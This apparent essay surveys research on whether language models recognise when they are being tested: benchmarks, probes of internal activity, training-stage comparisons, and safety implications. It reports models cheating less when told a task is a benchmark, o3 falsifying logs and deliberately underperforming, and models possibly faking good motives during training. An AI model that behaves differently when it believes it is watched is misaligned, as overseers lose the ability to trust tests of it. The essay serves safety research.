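During pre-training, before developers train it to act as an assistant, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. One view is that this gives the model little reason to work out which model it is. The words of an old recipe don't depend on which model will later predict them, so knowing its own name and maker doesn't help a model predict them. Carlsmith finds it unclear whether pre-training gives a model any incentive to form much of a concept of itself.

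The objection is that some text does depend on facts about the model or its training. Web pages may contain the output of AI systems, including earlier versions of the same model, and a model that understood how it writes could predict these pages better. Knowing how developers selected the training text could also help. Suppose they removed duplicates, and a page begins exactly like a famous speech that the model has already learned from the training text. On the open web, 99 out of 100 such pages might be copies of the speech and one a parody. But the training text contains only one copy, so this page must be the parody. A model that relied on web frequencies would give the parody a probability of 0.01, while one that knew duplicates had been removed would give it a probability near 1. That knowledge would reduce prediction error by about 6.6 bits where the two texts diverge.

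Such cases are probably rare, and a model could learn that familiar openings tend to continue in unfamiliar ways without any concept of itself. So pre-training rewards some self-knowledge, but probably not much. When a model acts and receives rewards, facts about the model affect the outcome far more often.

### How well models recognise tests

Most of the recent measurements concern one part of situational awareness, the ability to recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its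 family. Models from all three companies rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so they judged partly by style.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 somewhat older models with 36 people on a range of abilities. The median model outscored people on only one, judging whether a text came from testing, training or real use. A model can do this well using general knowledge, without any information about its own situation, just as a person can judge records of other people's conversations.

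Other researchers measure awareness that a model shows without being asked about it. Some count statements of this awareness in the model's reasoning, as Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, did for two OpenAI models, according to the news site Forkast. Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judging model gives a score of 6 or more out of 10 when this activity connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice.

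| Model | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, during training by reward | Statements about being in an alignment test | 2% at the start, 20.6% at the end | Schoen and Nitishinskaya |
| GPT-5.5, intermediate version | Statements about being in an alignment test | 43% | Forkast |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Statements about being in an alignment test | 16% | Forkast |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal awareness connected to a choice | 35% | cheema |
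| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness connected to a choice | 43% | cheema |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures come from different methods and scenarios, so they can't be compared. The fall from 43 to 16 percent doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol recognises fewer tests, because it may just write less about them.

A model's statements can diverge from its internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple probes on six open models. In every model, the best probe scored above 0.7, on the same scale as before, at distinguishing test questions from ordinary requests. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation across prompts between the probe's reading and the model's statements never exceeded 0.19. The probes may detect something simpler than awareness. *Representational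 Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may merely be familiar with benchmark questions from its training data.

Recognising a test also doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that a model may represent the difference between tests and real use without acting on it, and that its behaviour may change merely because of formatting. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment with a task that tempted models to cheat. With one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

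Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved their success rates in opposite directions. All six models studied also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of behaving well only when tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists similar conflicting results from earlier work, in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often some models acted covertly but hardly affected the answers of others.

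### Whether the measurements separate the origins

The rise in o3's awareness began after pre-training, so it can't come from text alone. It occurred while OpenAI was training the model's capabilities, before any safety training. Longer reasoning doesn't explain it either, because in one test the share of responses with reasoning about graders or oversight rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

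In another test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and its awareness of being evaluated rose during training. It didn't rise in a version where scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. These results fit better with the awareness coming from anticipating graders and consequences than from saving tokens. But OpenAI didn't vary the pressure to ration computation, so the comparison can't rule out that this pressure also contributed.

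By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 already reasoned about a grader in most long coding tasks at the start of training by reward, although the prompts didn't mention one. The habit must therefore have formed at an earlier stage. The rate then stayed roughly constant, and in training tasks related to alignment it was only about 5 percent at the end. Anthropic's training data include text generated by other models, which might have passed the habit on, but that is a conjecture.

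Heidari and colleagues provide the best comparison of training stages. They used the Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish intermediate versions. Their probes could already separate test questions from ordinary requests after pre-training. The separation improved after training on example replies and then remained stable. In the larger Olmo model, the share of outputs with some sign of awareness rose from 0.9 percent after pre-training to 3.4 percent after training on example replies and 6.1 percent in the final reasoning version.

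These results suggest that the internal distinction comes mainly from text and examples. But a model that predicts text has to distinguish exam questions from casual chat, because different text follows each. It can do so without representing itself as the one taking the exam, so the distinction found after pre-training may be only general knowledge.

Developers can teach a model to treat a situation as a test by training it on invented documents, without training it to manage its computation. Hua and colleagues trained a model on such documents about Wood Labs, a fictional company that evaluates AI systems. *The Value Axis* (2026) then measured an internal signal that tracks the model's estimate of how well it is doing. The only clue to a test was a system prompt that mentioned Wood Labs, followed by a neutral question. In the original model, the signal was nearly the same as in ordinary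 use, but in the trained model it was about 0.7 standard deviations higher. This doesn't show that other models learn to recognise tests in this way.

None of these studies varied how strictly a model had to ration its computation, so none can show how much rationing contributes to situational awareness. The experiment proposed earlier, with copies of one model under different penalties for reasoning, could show this if researchers also measured how well each copy recognised when it was being tested.

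### What follows for safety

If control of computation does bring situational awareness, then improving how an agent rations its time and memory would also make it better at recognising tests and monitors, and tests would become less informative. To prevent this, developers could accept less efficient agents, move the control out of the model, as Anthropic's automatic summaries do, or remove clues from the information they give the model, for instance by showing the same token budget in every product and test.

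If developers can train an agent's model of its own computation separately from its situational awareness, they could give it accurate estimates of its memory and competence while withholding information about its maker and its monitors. Carlsmith considers avoiding situational awareness an important approach to explore, especially for coding and perhaps for some safety research. Even a delay would help, because developers could shape a model's goals before it understood its training well enough to fake them. But Carlsmith doesn't want to rely on avoiding situational awareness, since capable models may infer what developers withhold. Separate training also has a drawback, because anyone who can train a model further could add the knowledge of tests it lacks, much as Hua and colleagues did.

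Once a model has situational awareness, it is hard to verify that training has removed it. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify logs, reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 percent of responses late in capability training to 2.7 percent in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing such thoughts down. In a test of deliberate underperformance, reasoning about graders or oversight rose over the same period from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

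Developers can also try to reduce the effect of situational awareness on behaviour, whatever its source. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If an agent does this, tests remain informative even when it knows it is being tested. Checking this requires measuring how awareness changes behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but very little about the direction or size of the effect.
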